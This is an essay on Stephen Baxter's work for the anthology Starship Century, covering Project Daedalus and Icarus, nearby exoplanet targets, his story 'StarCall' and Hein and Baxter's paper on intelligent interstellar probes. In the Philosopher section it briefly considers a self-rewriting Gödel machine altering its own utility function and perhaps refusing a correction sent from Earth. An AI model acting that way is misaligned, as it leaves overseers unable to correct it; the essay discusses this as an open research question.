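# Stephen Baxter, Starship Century and the case for interstellar expansion

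## Baxter's part in Starship Century and its background

Stephen Baxter, born in Liverpool in 1957, is a British science fiction writer who also publishes technical papers on interstellar travel. He has a mathematics degree from Cambridge and an engineering doctorate from Southampton, and taught mathematics, physics and information technology before becoming a full-time writer in 1995. He is also a chartered engineer and a Fellow of the British Interplanetary Society (BIS). Much of his fiction is set in the deep future. His Xeelee Sequence follows humanity over billions of years, and each novel in his Manifold trilogy explores a different answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of other civilisations in a galaxy so old and large. In 2013 he contributed an essay and a short story to *Starship Century*, an anthology on whether people will begin to build starships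 this century. He wrote the essay, "Starship Destinations", with the astronomer Ian Crawford. The story, "StarCall", is about an artificial mind on its way to Alpha Centauri.

### From Daedalus to Icarus

The BIS, which Philip Cleator founded in 1933, promotes spaceflight and publishes the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* (JBIS). Its best-known work is probably Project Daedalus. A group of volunteers first met in January 1973 to find out whether a starship was possible with current or near-future technology, and published their design in 1978. *Project Icarus* (Long, Obousy and colleagues, 2010) gives its main figures. Daedalus was to be an uncrewed two-stage ship, nearly 200 metres long. Its engines would fire pellets of deuterium and helium-3 into a chamber 250 times a second. Electron beams would squeeze each pellet until its nuclei fused, and a magnetic field would direct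 the debris out of the back at about 10,000 km a second. The first stage would burn 46,000 tonnes of fuel in two years and drop away, and the second would burn another 4,000 tonnes. The ship would then coast at 12% of the speed of light (0.12c) to Barnard's Star, 5.9 light-years away, and arrive in under 50 years with a payload of 450 tonnes, including 18 probes.

The speed follows from the masses. Each burn adds the exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the rocket's mass before the burn to its mass after. The empty stages have masses of 1,690 and 980 tonnes. If the 980 tonnes includes the payload, the first burn cuts the rocket's mass by a factor of 7.9 and the second by a factor of 5.1. The two logarithms add up to about 3.7, which gives a final speed of 37,000 km a second, or 0.12c.

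The same calculation shows why Daedalus could not stop. The two factors multiply to about 40, and braking with the same engine would square that to 1,600. The ship would therefore fly past the star. At 0.12c it would cover the distance from the Earth to the Sun in about 70 minutes, so after decades of travel it would spend only some hours close to the star.

Project Icarus, which Long and colleagues proposed at a BIS meeting in September 2009, aimed to redo the Daedalus design using 30 more years of fusion research. It kept the fusion engine and the freedom to choose among target stars, but added a requirement to slow down at the destination and allowed a flight of up to a century. Baxter (2010), in *Project Icarus*, one of the team's early papers, identified the longer flight as a significant break with Daedalus. The extra time also makes braking more practical. A ship that takes a century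 to reach Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light-years away, needs to average only 0.043c. Speeding up to that and slowing down again requires a total velocity change of about 0.086c, less than Daedalus needed just to speed up.

Icarus did not finish as planned. *Project Icarus*, a 2025 JBIS review by Swinney, Freeland and colleagues, describes an 85-page plan with ten phases and twenty modules, meant to take five years. The research phases went well and produced many papers, but the team found it hard to turn that research into a ship design. Work on three designs (Ghost, UDD and Zeus) soon petered out, while work on two others, Firefly and Pegasus, continued for years past the original deadline. Swinney and colleagues conclude that the study outlined credible ways for a mainly fusion-powered ship to put a large scientific payload into orbit around a nearby star in under 100 years. This is the team's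 assessment of its own work, and what it outlined falls well short of a finished design.

The last Icarus papers came out between August and December 2025, and Davies (2026) collects their abstracts in *The Journals*. Pegasus would carry 150 tonnes over 4.3 light-years in about a century. Its lasers would have to put up to 145 megajoules into each fuel capsule. The designers scaled up from experiments at the National Ignition Facility, an American laser laboratory that began with 1.8 megajoules. Kelvin Long, who designed Pegasus, concedes that it is still far from existing technology.

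### The anthology

The twin brothers James Benford, a microwave physicist, and Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, edited *Starship Century*. West, in *Starship Century, ed. James & Gregory Benford*, lists twelve essays (counting the introduction and afterword), nine stories and a poem. Two of these pieces are Baxter's. All the fiction was new except Joe Haldeman's "Tricentennial", which had won a Hugo Award in 1977. The essayists take different positions, so the other essays can't be assumed to reflect Baxter's views. Robert Zubrin works out how large the world economy must grow before it can pay for a starship, Martin Rees expects that the first travellers to the stars will not be human, and Stephen Hawking contributes two pages on survival.

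Accounts of the book's origin disagree. Skran (2014), in the National Space Society review *Starship Century*, traces it to the 2011 100 Year Starship Symposium, as does the book description in FictionDB's *Starship Century*. Fourmilab's review, *Starship Century*, instead ties it to a symposium in San Diego in May 2013. West conflates the two meetings and places the 2011 one in San Diego, but it took place in Orlando, according to the interstellar-flight site Centauri Dreams.

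The dates show that the book originated in 2011. Adam Crowl, who wrote the chapter on the history of starship designs, recalls in *Report from Starship Century* (2013) that he began it more than a year before the San Diego meeting and had "no inkling" that there would be one. According to Centauri Dreams' *Update on Starship Century Symposium* (2013), a notice based on information from James Benford, the meeting celebrated the book's publication, with copies on sale for the first time on 21 May. How much of the text grew out of the Orlando talks is less clear.

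Reviewers liked Starship Century. West called it important, and the Fourmilab reviewer called it an excellent survey. Skran complained about the typos but recommended it to anyone who would read only one book on the subject. He was more critical of Baxter and Crawford's essay, which he called "well written but already obsolete".

### "Starship Destinations"

According to West's summary, the essay covers the fast-growing number and variety of exoplanets (planets of other stars) within 50 light-years, how astronomers find and classify them, and the requirements they set for a probe. The detail here comes from Crawford's papers for Icarus and his 2013 talks, whose figures may not always match the essay's. They also cover a smaller region. In *Project Icarus*, a paper on choosing a target star, Crawford (2011) considers only stars within 15 light-years, because a fusion ship could get no farther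 in a century at 0.15c, a speed he thought close to the upper limit.

Within that distance he counted 56 stars in 38 systems. Forty-one are red dwarfs, which are much smaller and dimmer than the Sun, and only two (Alpha Centauri A and Tau Ceti) belong to the Sun's class. In 2011 just two of the 56 had known planets. Epsilon Eridani, 10.5 light-years away, has a giant planet about one and a half times as massive as Jupiter on a very elongated orbit. GJ 674, 14.8 light-years away, has a planet of about 11 Earth masses that circles it every 4.7 days, probably too close for life. By October 2013 Crawford could add planets at Alpha Centauri B and Tau Ceti. Ashworth, who heard him speak that month, noted in *Starship Century Symposium, London* (2013) that the four detections varied in reliability.

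Astronomers had found the planets of Epsilon Eridani and GJ 674 by the radial velocity method. A planet's gravity swings its star in a small circle, so the star's light shifts towards blue as the star approaches us and towards red as it recedes. The size of the shift gives a minimum mass for the planet. Heavy planets on tight orbits are the easiest to find, especially around light stars, which swing more.

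The transit method detects the slight dimming of a star as a planet crosses its face. It gives the planet's width but not its mass, and it works only if the orbit is edge-on to the observer. NASA's Kepler telescope monitored about 100,000 stars this way. They were at least 150 light-years away, so Kepler could show how common planets are but not which of the stars near the Sun have them.

Microlensing depends on one star happening to pass in front of another. The nearer star's gravity bends and brightens the light of the star behind it, and a planet adds a short extra flash. The method is best at finding planets on wide orbits. Radial velocity surveys had found giant planets around about 2% of red dwarfs, but adding the microlensing results raised Crawford's estimate to about 18%.

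Classification in the Kepler data goes by size. These are the preliminary figures that Crawford used, for planets that take less than 138 days to go round their star:

| Class | Radius (Earth = 1) | Share of stars with one |
|---|---|---|
| Earth-size | under 1.25 | 5.4% |
| Super-Earth-size | 1.25 to 2 | 6.8% |
| Neptune-size | 2 to 6 | 19.3% |
| Jupiter-size | 6 to 15 | 2.4% |
| Very large | over 15 | 0.15% |

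The shares add up to 34%. Crawford concluded that about 30% of nearby stars, give or take 10, should have planets, or some 17 of his 56. He called this a lower limit because nobody had yet had time to find small planets on year-long orbits. In the London talk two years later, he said that virtually all ordinary stars have planets.

Crawford argued in London that probes are still needed, despite all that telescopes can do, because only a landing could confirm life on another planet. A telescope might detect water, carbon dioxide and ozone in a planet's air, but those gases would not prove that anything lives there, still less show what it is like. The Earth's own spectrum must have looked much the same for two billion years while life on the planet changed enormously.

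Crawford (2016), in *Project Icarus*, a paper on probes and instruments, works out what that would take. He wants two to four craft to orbit the star, six to eight to orbit planets, eight to twelve entry probes and balloons for atmospheres, six to eight landers (at least two able to float), two to four craft to visit asteroids or comets, and 30 to 50 small penetrators that bury themselves in airless ground. He estimates the mass of each from its nearest real equivalent, such as the Cassini probe to Saturn for a planetary orbiter and the Mars Science Laboratory for a lander. The total is 28 to 41 tonnes. Fuel and engines for moving around the target system add roughly 55 tonnes, which he admits is a crude estimate, and instruments for use on the way add 10, which makes about 100. Structure and communications double that to 200 tonnes, all of which the ship must bring to a stop, compared with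 150 for Pegasus.

### Was the essay already obsolete?

Skran had a point about the list of planets. NASA's count of confirmed exoplanets passed 6,000 in September 2025, compared with about 500 in Crawford's 2011 paper. Even the list of stars was out of date by 2013, when astronomers found a pair of brown dwarfs, objects too small to shine as true stars, only 6.5 light-years away. Crawford told the San Diego audience about the discovery, according to *Starship Century*, a longer account of that meeting by Crowl (2013). The planet at Alpha Centauri B, the most exciting of the four that Crawford listed in London, turned out not to exist. A reanalysis in 2015 traced the signal to the way the observers had sampled and processed their data.

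The reasoning has held up better than the list. By 2011 observers had ruled out planets heavier than about 2.5 to 4 Earths in the habitable zone of Proxima Centauri, the region where liquid water could exist on a planet's surface. Crawford pointed out that a planet like the Earth could still be there, and thought it quite likely that one or more of the nearby red dwarfs had small planets. In August 2016 astronomers announced Proxima b, a rocky world in that zone, 4.2 light-years away, which Centauri Dreams' *On Breakthrough Discuss* (2017) introduced as a neighbour. Astronomers have since found a second planet around Proxima, closer in and probably too hot, and a third that remains unconfirmed. In 2024 and 2025 they reported four planets around Barnard's Star, all lighter than the Earth. The Daedalus team had chosen that star partly because of a report, since disproved, that it had a giant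 planet.

Crawford also ranked Alpha Centauri first among targets. It has three stars of different types. A and B are roughly like the Sun and orbit each other, while Proxima is a distant red dwarf. He would have chosen another target only if Alpha Centauri had no planets and some other nearby star had a habitable one. The discovery of the planet Proxima b makes that ranking safer than it was in 2013. In August 2025 two teams reported that the James Webb Space Telescope had seen a possible gas giant of about Saturn's mass around A. It appeared in one observation, in August 2024, but not in two attempts in early 2025. A planet that had moved into the star's glare would explain the later non-detections, but the object was still only a candidate.

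Icarus chose Alpha Centauri as its target, as Smith (2016) notes in *Navigation to the Alpha Centauri System*, and Baxter studied how one ship could explore the system's three stars. In *Project Icarus*, Baxter (2016) has the main ship brake at A and B and send out its subprobes on Hohmann ellipses, paths that just touch the orbit a probe leaves and the orbit it is heading for. These paths are slow but save fuel, and the ship has time because it stays in the system. A single subprobe separates early in the voyage and flies past Proxima without stopping. The early release matters because Proxima is about 2.2 degrees from A and B in the sky. A subprobe that leaves at the start of the cruise needs a sideways speed of about 4% of its forward speed to get there, and one that leaves halfway needs twice that. Baxter offered the scheme as a proof of concept, with hypothetical planets around A and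 B.

The paper appeared in the same year as the discovery of Proxima b, which upset its priorities. The orbiters and landers would go to Alpha Centauri A and B, which had no confirmed planets, while Proxima, which had one, would get only a flyby. Crawford had allowed for this in 2011, writing that if planets were found at Proxima but not at A or B, the ship might do better to stop at Proxima and send the flyby probe to the other two.

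## "StarCall" and the problem of a probe that outlasts its support

The discovery of Proxima b upset Baxter's plan for an unbuilt ship, but in "StarCall" plans change after launch. A boy on Earth and the artificial mind aboard a probe exchange messages for most of a human lifetime, while the people who launched the probe lose interest in the mission. Baxter had approached the same problem as an engineer three years earlier, in a paper on the risks of a century-long flight.

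### The story

Paul Gilster, who writes Centauri Dreams, quotes the passage in which the probe, Sannah III, introduces herself. A laboratory at NASA's Ames research base made four copies of her mind, and she was the one most keen to go. One of her "sisters" stays at Ames as a backup for engineers to study if something goes wrong on the ship, and the other two get different work. Sannah knows that she will never come home. "I chose this path freely," she says, and she thinks the cause is worthy. She may well mean it, but the laboratory made it more likely that one copy would agree by making four and sending the keenest.

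The mission sells shares to the public under the name StarCall, and each buyer gets one exchange of messages with the ship every ten years. Paul Freeman's father buys him a package, and Paul makes his first call when he is five, according to Jeff Koeppen, one of the readers who review the story on Goodreads' *Obelisk* page. (*Obelisk* is the 2016 collection in which Baxter reprinted it.)

West counts seven calls over 70 years. In that time Paul grows up and grows old, and the warming seas rise. The calls can't be live conversations. The voyage to Alpha Centauri should take 80 years, at an average speed of 0.054c. If the ship kept to that speed throughout, Paul would wait a little over a year for the answer to a call made ten years after launch, and nearly seven years for the answer to one made after sixty. Geary (2016), reviewing the collection, describes the messages as a mixture of trivia,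 science and philosophy.

At some point people give up on the ships that were supposed to follow Sannah, and she finds out long afterwards. A radio message takes only 4.3 years to reach Alpha Centauri, so distance can't explain the delay. Either somebody kept the news from her or nobody thought to send it. Gilster says only that she may not have all the facts. One of his readers compared her to HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001*. HAL also had a twin on the ground, but his trouble was the opposite of hers, because he knew the secret of his mission and had orders to hide it from the crew.

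The reviewers avoid giving away the ending, and they differ about its mood. West's reading is the darkest. He thinks an AI's mind may have a darker, subconscious side that "reacts badly to being rejected or marginalized", and that the people in the story overlooked this. The Worlds in Ink reviewer (*Obelisk*, 2017) feels for Sannah and finds the story sad, but calls the ending hopeful, or at least as hopeful as this collection gets. Willmetts (2013), on the site SFCrowsnest, mentions a "fall and rise of space travel", which suggests that spaceflight recovers, though he thinks the story could have ended better. Geary mentions an unforeseeable spin-off from the pen-pal scheme and takes the moral to be that people must keep talking and keep watching the skies.

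These readings can all be true, since Sannah could react badly and things could still turn out well. However, West is the only reviewer who mentions the subconscious as an explanation for her behaviour. Sannah's words, as quoted by Gilster, are calm and rather formal.

### Why Sannah needs successors

*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) describes the engineering and uses Sannah as an example of a "Philosopher", a probe that can set its own programme of work. A station in Earth orbit accelerates her with a mass beam, so she needs no fuel for that part of the voyage. Nothing at Alpha Centauri can slow her down, so she has to carry a fusion engine for braking. Once there, she is to build a second mass-beam station from local material.

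Later ships could brake against the second station's beam, as Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) explains. They could then carry cargo instead of a fusion engine and its fuel. Hein and Baxter say the cargoes could be orders of magnitude larger.

The Daedalus figures give a rough estimate of the saving. To stop from 0.054c with an exhaust speed of 10,000 km a second, a ship must start braking with five times its final mass, so four-fifths of what the first beam pushes is fuel. Leaving out the engine and tanks as well might double the saving, to a factor of about ten. For a larger saving, the later ships would have to fly faster or get a stronger push. At Daedalus's 0.12c, the fuel alone multiplies the mass by nearly 40, so a beam at the far end saves much more mass on a fast ship than on a slow one.

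Michel Lamontagne's *beyond the first mission* describes fusion ships going ahead to prepare the way, as in the story. He suggests that beams may one day make fusion engines obsolete for crews, and that fusion ships would then be used to set up the beam stations.

Sannah could presumably still explore the planets if nobody followed her. But the station is the main product of her mission, and it has no use without other ships. When people on Earth cancel those ships, they remove most of the reason for her voyage, even though her own ship still works. The loss needn't be permanent, because a later generation could change its mind, and a finished station would make the next voyage much easier.

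### The beam

Baxter took the ship's name from Friedrich Wilhelm Mader's *Wunderwelten*, a 1911 adventure novel for young readers. In it, a 50-metre sphere called Sannah travels to Alpha Centauri by antigravity. Baxter's ship has a "Singer-Nordley-Crowl" drive, and all three names belong to real people.

Clifford Singer, a physicist then at Princeton, had the original idea for pellet-stream propulsion in 1979. A beam of charged particles could push a starship, but the particles have the same charge and repel each other, so the beam spreads. Singer proposed firing pellets of a few grams each instead, at up to a quarter of the speed of light. *Questions Concerning Pellet-Stream Propulsion* (Singer, 1981) summarises the method. A launcher in the Solar System fires the pellets, equipment along the route keeps them in line, and the ship ionises them and bounces them off a pusher plate.

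Pellets waste less energy than light does. In Centauri Dreams' *‘Smart Pellets’ and Interstellar Propulsion* (2014), the writer and researcher Gerald Nordley explains that reflected light still leaves at the speed of light, carrying away much of its energy. A mirror moving at 0.05c reflects about 90% of the energy that reaches it. But a pellet flying twice as fast as the ship comes to rest when it bounces off, giving the ship all its energy. The launcher can maintain this ratio by firing faster pellets as the ship speeds up.

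The equipment would be enormous. Centauri Dreams' *Clifford Singer* (2014) describes an accelerator 100,000 km long in the outer Solar System, and several dozen correcting stations spaced at 340 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. To reach a quarter of the speed of light in 100,000 km, a pellet would have to withstand nearly three million times the Earth's gravity for almost three seconds. Sannah's accelerator could be shorter, because her pellets would need to reach only about 0.11c. At the same acceleration, that would take a track of 19,000 km, which is still longer than the Earth's diameter.

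Early critics worried that dust between the stars would scatter the pellets. Singer replied that pellets heavier than a gram should be safe, and that the galaxy's magnetic field would not be a serious obstacle either. In *Comments On “Interstellar Propulsion Using A Pellet Stream For Momentum Transfer”*, Ruppe (1981) reworked Singer's calculation for a launcher with a constant power supply, which he thought more practical.

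The accelerator looks like the weakest part of the scheme. An anonymous commenter on the Centauri Dreams article, signing as Eniac, objected that anything much bigger than an ion can carry only a tiny electric charge for its mass, and that he knew of no plausible design for a machine to accelerate such an object to these speeds. The difficulty is real, and the article offers no solution.

Nordley's version, published in *Analog* in 1999, would need no correcting stations because its pellets steer themselves. As Centauri Dreams describes the design, solar-powered launchers fire the pellets, a laser on the ship turns them into plasma, and a magnetic mirror reflects the plasma to produce thrust. But the steering parts would have to survive the launch. The electronics in guided artillery shells withstand roughly 15,000 g. At that limit, even Sannah's slower pellets would need a track about 3.6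 million km long, more than nine times the distance to the Moon.

In his chapter of the anthology, Crowl imagined supplying the power with a one-gigawatt solar power satellite that builds a copy of itself every year, with the copies doing the same. Within a few decades, he wrote, they could drive a 1,000-ton ship to 0.86c at 5 g. The arithmetic holds up. The launch would take about four months and need an average of eight million gigawatts, about 400 times the power humanity uses. If no energy were wasted, the satellites could supply that after 23 yearly doublings. The plan depends on a satellite that can copy itself, which nobody has built.

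Researchers are still working on related ideas. One is to neutralise a particle beam so that it doesn't repel itself, but Centauri Dreams' *Sails Driven by Diverging Neutral Particle Beams* calculates that a hydrogen beam would still spread by about 4.5 km for every million km it travels, or nearly 700 km over the distance from the Earth to the Sun. *Wind–Pellet Shear Sailing* (2022) uses pellets only to raise a probe's speed from 0.02c to 0.055c, and other methods for the rest. The probe would put 500 kg of instruments into orbit at Alpha Centauri 27 years after launch. Sannah's average speed is at the top of the pellets' speed range, so the ship in "StarCall" needs less speed than Singer hoped for, but it must carry an artificial mind, a fusion engine and the means to build a station.

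### A century on the ground

Baxter's 2010 paper for Icarus, subtitled *The Challenges of Mission Longevity*, is about the relation between the probe and its ground support, the people and equipment on Earth. Baxter expects major technological and cultural changes during a flight of up to a century and asks how they would affect that relation. He concludes that the designers should future-proof the mission as far as possible to reduce the risk. The paper's abstract refers to specific recommendations but does not list them.

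The real spacecraft ISEE-3 shows how technological change can strand a probe. NASA launched it in 1978 to study the solar wind, and in 1999 removed the transmitters that could send it commands. When ISEE-3 came back towards the Earth in 2014, it still worked, but NASA had no equipment to talk to it. Volunteers made contact by recreating the old transmitters in software and borrowing the Arecibo radio telescope. NASA had lost the ability to command a working probe 21 years after launch, and Icarus would need support for up to five times as long.

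Engineers can help with that sort of problem by choosing simple signals, writing everything down, and building a probe that can operate alone when nobody answers. Cultural change is harder to plan for. In "StarCall" the radio link works to the end, but people lose the will to send more ships, and no design for the probe could have prevented that. The share scheme may come closer to a safeguard than anything on board, because it gives private people a personal tie to the ship. Paul's begins when he is five, and he is still calling her after the follow-up programme has gone. As an engineer, Baxter might have approved of the scheme for that reason, whatever its worth as a way to raise money.

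The story also complicates the obvious remedy of making the probe so capable that it hardly needs the Earth. Sannah is very capable, yet she depends on home in a way that Daedalus would not have. An automatic probe would build its station whether or not anyone was coming. Sannah agreed to go because she thought the cause was worthwhile, and her work makes sense to her only if others will use it. If intelligence of her kind comes with reasons for acting, her designers have to maintain those reasons as well as her hardware.

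Telling her the truth is then partly a practical matter. A probe that sets its own programme has to decide how to use its time and materials, and Sannah can't decide well if she believes in ships that aren't coming. She might put off the station and survey the planets first. Consent matters too, because she volunteered for a mission with successors and people on Earth changed it without asking her. The argument for keeping quiet is that bad news could harm the only mind on board, many years from any help. West's reading gives that some support, but it fits telling her equally well, because Sannah learned the truth late and may have minded the silence as much as the cancellation.

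Fiction can't settle that disagreement. Baxter decided how Sannah would feel, so her reaction is no evidence that a real artificial mind would have a subconscious, or would suffer if its makers forgot it. One invented history also can't show how likely a space programme is to lose its backers. The history of real projects is a better guide, and the stalled designs of Icarus are a modest example.

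## The four kinds of intelligent probe in Hein and Baxter's paper

When a Mars rover meets an obstacle it can't deal with, it stops and waits for instructions from Earth. A probe at Alpha Centauri would have to wait about 8.6 years, because signals take 4.3 years each way. By then it would probably have missed whatever it needed instructions for. The probe therefore has to make most decisions itself, and Hein and Baxter try to work out how much intelligence that takes. Andreas Hein was writing for the Initiative for Interstellar Studies (i4is), a British research group, and JBIS published the paper in 2019.

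They sort probes into four classes by mission and list the abilities each class needs:

| Class | Mission | Abilities | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer | Carries out a set science programme | Recognising images and patterns in signals | Daedalus and Icarus |
| Philosopher | Devises its own science programme | An Explorer's, plus forming and testing hypotheses | AXIS in Greg Bear's *Queen of Angels* |
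| Founder | Builds habitats and perhaps raises settlers | A Philosopher's, plus finding and processing resources, design, construction and testing | Ilse in Vernor Vinge's "Long Shot" |
| Ambassador | Meets alien intelligence | A Philosopher's, plus translation and conversation | Starglider in Arthur C. Clarke's *The Fountains of Paradise* |

To compare the classes they use a measure from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who calls it pragmatic general intelligence. Take an agent π, meaning anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, and give it a goal g in an environment μ. V is the total reward it can expect, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its intelligence is the weighted sum over all environments and goals:

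Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g)

Here ν is the weight of the environment and γ is the weight of the goal. In the paper's example, an agent scores 0.4 whether it expects a reward of 0.2 on each of two goals or 0.4 on one and nothing on the other, so the measure counts both breadth and depth.

The example leaves out the weights. If each goal counted for half, both agents would still tie at 0.2. If the first goal counted for 0.9 and the second for 0.1, the specialist would score 0.36 and the all-rounder only 0.2. The ranking therefore depends on the weights, which are guesses for a planet that nobody has visited.

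### Explorer

An Explorer carries out a programme that people wrote before launch, in a star system that astronomers have already studied. It has to correct its course, repair faults, get into orbit in a double-star system and release its subprobes. It also makes small choices, such as which subprobe uses the radio link first. Hein and Baxter give the Daedalus and Icarus studies as examples, but no fictional Explorer.

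Hein and Baxter think existing methods could be enough. Deep learning would recognise features, and a genetic algorithm, which combines the best earlier plans into better ones, would put the tasks in order. The software learns from the Solar System, though, and they write that its intelligence falls towards zero as the destination becomes less like the Solar System. They get this result by assuming that the software scores almost nothing in unfamiliar places, so the formula restates the worry without adding evidence.

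A 3D printer on board would give an Explorer more options, but Hein and Baxter warn that these can do harm. A probe that prints itself a wider telescope might shift its centre of mass, burn more fuel to stay steady and stop working sooner.

### Philosopher

A Philosopher chooses its own questions. AXIS, the probe in Bear's 1990 novel, sees circular structures on a planet of Alpha Centauri, supposes somebody built them, and later disproves the idea. Sannah III of "StarCall" is another of the paper's examples, but she fits the class badly because her main job is to build a beam station. The paper's definition allows a Philosopher only limited use of local material, and its list of abilities includes construction only for Founders.

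One possible design for the mind is the Gödel machine, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. One part of its program acts on the world, while another searches for a proof that changing the program would bring more reward. The machine rewrites itself only when it finds such a proof. Hein and Baxter infer that it would do at least as well as an Explorer in every environment. That is too strong, because the proofs are about expected reward, and a change that increases reward on average can still do badly in some environments.

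A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the utility function that adds up its rewards. Hein and Baxter call it an open research question how anyone could be sure that the machine wouldn't then do harm, and they don't try to answer it. Distance makes the problem worse, because engineers would learn of a bad change from the probe's reports 4.3 years after it happened. Their correction would take another 4.3 years to arrive, and the altered machine might not accept it.

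Some Philosophers might also copy themselves. If a machine only builds a copy of itself from instructions, the copy has no instructions and can't reproduce. A solution that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann uses two machines. One duplicates the instructions, and the other follows them to build both machines. The new machines can then use the copied instructions to repeat the process.

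In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler saw that self-replicating probes are attractive because the sender pays for only the first one. That year Robert Freitas described a version of Daedalus whose payload would set up an industry at the target star and build another Daedalus, but he gave no details of the AI.

Self-replication is sound in principle, but the engineering is far behind. Robots that copy themselves have so far started from prefabricated parts, whereas a probe would have to start from rock and ice and adapt its design to whatever it found. Sintering, which heats powder until the grains stick together, works on many kinds of soil but may give weaker parts, while pure metals and alloys need a specialised process for each metal. Hein and Baxter suggest partial replication as a first step, in which the probe makes more of its own parts as its industry grows. Hein continued this work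 with Borgue in a 2020 concept design for near-term self-replicating probes, which i4is lists.

### Founder

A Founder prepares a place for people to live. The people could follow in a large crewed ship, but that would be extremely expensive, so Hein and Baxter also consider the seedship, which carries embryos or genetic data and raises the first settlers when it arrives. The simplest kind carries frozen embryos. A more advanced one carries stem cells, receives DNA sequences by radio, prints the DNA and reprograms the cells with it. This would spare the genetic material decades of radiation. Biologists have already built a machine that makes DNA from data, but it is very inefficient.

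In Vinge's "Long Shot" (1972), Ilse is the mind of a seedship on a 10,000-year flight to Alpha Centauri. Her parts fail one after another until she forgets her mission, and only a backup memory lets her complete it. The story ends as the harder task of raising the children begins.

Adam Crowl, Hein and a third colleague had proposed android parents with good language software. In the 2018 paper, Hein and Baxter call this "perhaps optimistic", because nobody knows exactly what a child needs from other people. They mention deaf children in Nicaragua who developed their own sign language in the 1970s, which suggests that some culture can arise without teaching. But those children had families and one another, so their case is weak evidence about a nursery run by machines. The palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall predicts that infants stranded with no adults at all would develop pathologically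 and die out. Seedship children would be somewhere between these two cases.

The children would also need the microbes that live in and on the human body. People may pick up many of these from one another, so a seedship would have to supply them. The paper's figure of ten thousand microbes for every human cell is far too high; biologists now think the numbers are about equal. Somebody would also have to choose the children's values in advance. Hein and Baxter ask whether it would be right to imprint a religious or libertarian outlook, and point out that ordinary parents pass on values too.

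Martin Rees, a former Astronomer Royal, thinks machines will probably make the journey instead of humans, which would avoid these problems. In his *Starship Century* essay "To the Ends of the Universe", quoted and summarised in Centauri Dreams' *Starflight* (2013), he predicts that privately funded adventurers will settle other parts of the Solar System, accepting high risks and perhaps one-way tickets. Their descendants will use genetic engineering to adapt, while machine intelligence advances. The travellers who leave for the stars will most likely be "silicon-based (and potentially immortal) entities", for whom a voyage of many thousands of years is no great hardship. Robert Bradbury, who wrote on artificial intelligence and the search for alien life, went further in a comment that Centauri Dreams reprinted, arguing that the only pioneers fully adapted to space will be pure information.

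Hein and Baxter's Founder prepares a home for people, whereas Rees's travellers go for goals of their own, which he says nobody can predict. Hein and Baxter also expect the first probe around the middle of this century, while Rees writes, in a passage that Gizmodo published, that star travel could be feasible by the end of the third millennium.

### Ambassador

The radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell proposed the Ambassador in 1960. Two civilisations 1,000 light-years apart would wait 2,000 years for each answer by radio, but a probe already in the other system could answer at once. It might announce itself by echoing local broadcasts. To communicate further, it would have to translate and converse. It would also need some political sense, since speaking to only one country could set off a rivalry.

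Starglider, the probe in Clarke's 1979 novel, learns English and Mandarin from broadcasts as it approaches. It refuses to explain advanced technology, saying in a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Talking to Starglider* (2023) that it may not describe a higher culture's technology to a lower one. Yet it refutes Thomas Aquinas's theology and puts an end to much of religion. Hein and Baxter wonder whether this was deliberate. Either way, a probe barred from sharing technology can still change its hosts in many other ways by talking to them.

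Baxter had already considered the rules for such a meeting in *Project Icarus* (2013), a paper on encounters with extraterrestrial intelligence. He calls contact a low-probability but high-impact event, so he would prepare Icarus by adapting its radio and science instruments rather than adding equipment specially for aliens. He also notes that no publicly agreed policy exists for this kind of contact. Before launch, he wants a policy that weighs the benefits of a friendly meeting against the danger to humanity of a hostile one.

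The 2018 paper credits him with two rules for the probe. It should not harm the aliens, a rule he calls a Prime Directive after the one in *Star Trek*. It should also not endanger humanity, for instance by revealing where the Earth is, so it might hide the path of its approach. The second rule would be hard for Icarus to keep, because a ship that brakes with a fusion engine spends a long time firing its exhaust towards the star it is approaching. Anyone there with good telescopes could see it coming and trace its path back.

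### Can a probe prove that an alien is safe?

Hein and Baxter argue that the Ambassador can never show that an alien program is safe. Any alien intelligence is likely to be much older than ours, may well be a machine, and would probably be more capable than the probe. Suppose that the probe nevertheless obtains the alien's complete code. A program called ProofSeeker searches through all possible proofs and halts only if it finds one for a statement X, here "the alien program is safe". By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if ProofSeeker halts on X, then X is true" can also prove X itself. Hein and Baxter say that the probe's weaker powers of deduction rule this out.

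The theorem supports Hein and Baxter's argument less than they suggest. It limits what a system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. Whether the probe can prove X is a separate question, and they answer it by assuming that a weaker program can't prove a stronger one safe. That assumption is false for some programs. If an alien program could output only a single yes or no, a simple checker could confirm that limit without following the program's reasoning, however skilled it was. No method works for every program, but engineers have proved important properties of particular ones, including a whole operating-system kernel. The alien could also supply a proof for the probe to check, which is usually much easier than finding one.

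The practical difficulties look more serious. The probe would need a precise definition of "safe" and a way to know that the alien was running the code the probe had received. So the more modest conclusion, that nobody can guarantee a safe encounter in general, still seems right. Hein and Baxter present the proof as a limited formal case and mention remedies for the obstacle, though these were proposed for a machine reasoning about its own successors.

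Hein and Baxter also argue that a meeting between one probe and one alien is "necessarily competitive", because there are so many possible reward functions that the two are very unlikely to share one. But different rewards alone don't make a game fully competitive, which would mean that one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose each side must pick one of two radio channels. If they pick the same one, the probe gets a reward of 3 and the alien gets 2, and otherwise both get nothing. Their rewards differ, yet each does best by helping the other. Hein and Baxter soon move away from the strict claim themselves, mentioning games with room for coordination and suggesting that empathy might help.

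### The 260-tonne mind

The mass estimate reuses a design from Hein (2016), *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, so it is probably more Hein's work than Baxter's. It assumes that a human-level mind needs as much computing power as a simulation of a human brain, which Hein and Baxter put at 10^20 operations a second. They start from the Spanish supercomputer MareNostrum, which performs 2.5 × 10^10 operations a second per kilogram, and assume that computing power per kilogram will improve 100,000-fold by 2050, to 2.5 × 10^15. Dividing 10^20 by that figure gives a computer mass of 40 tonnes.

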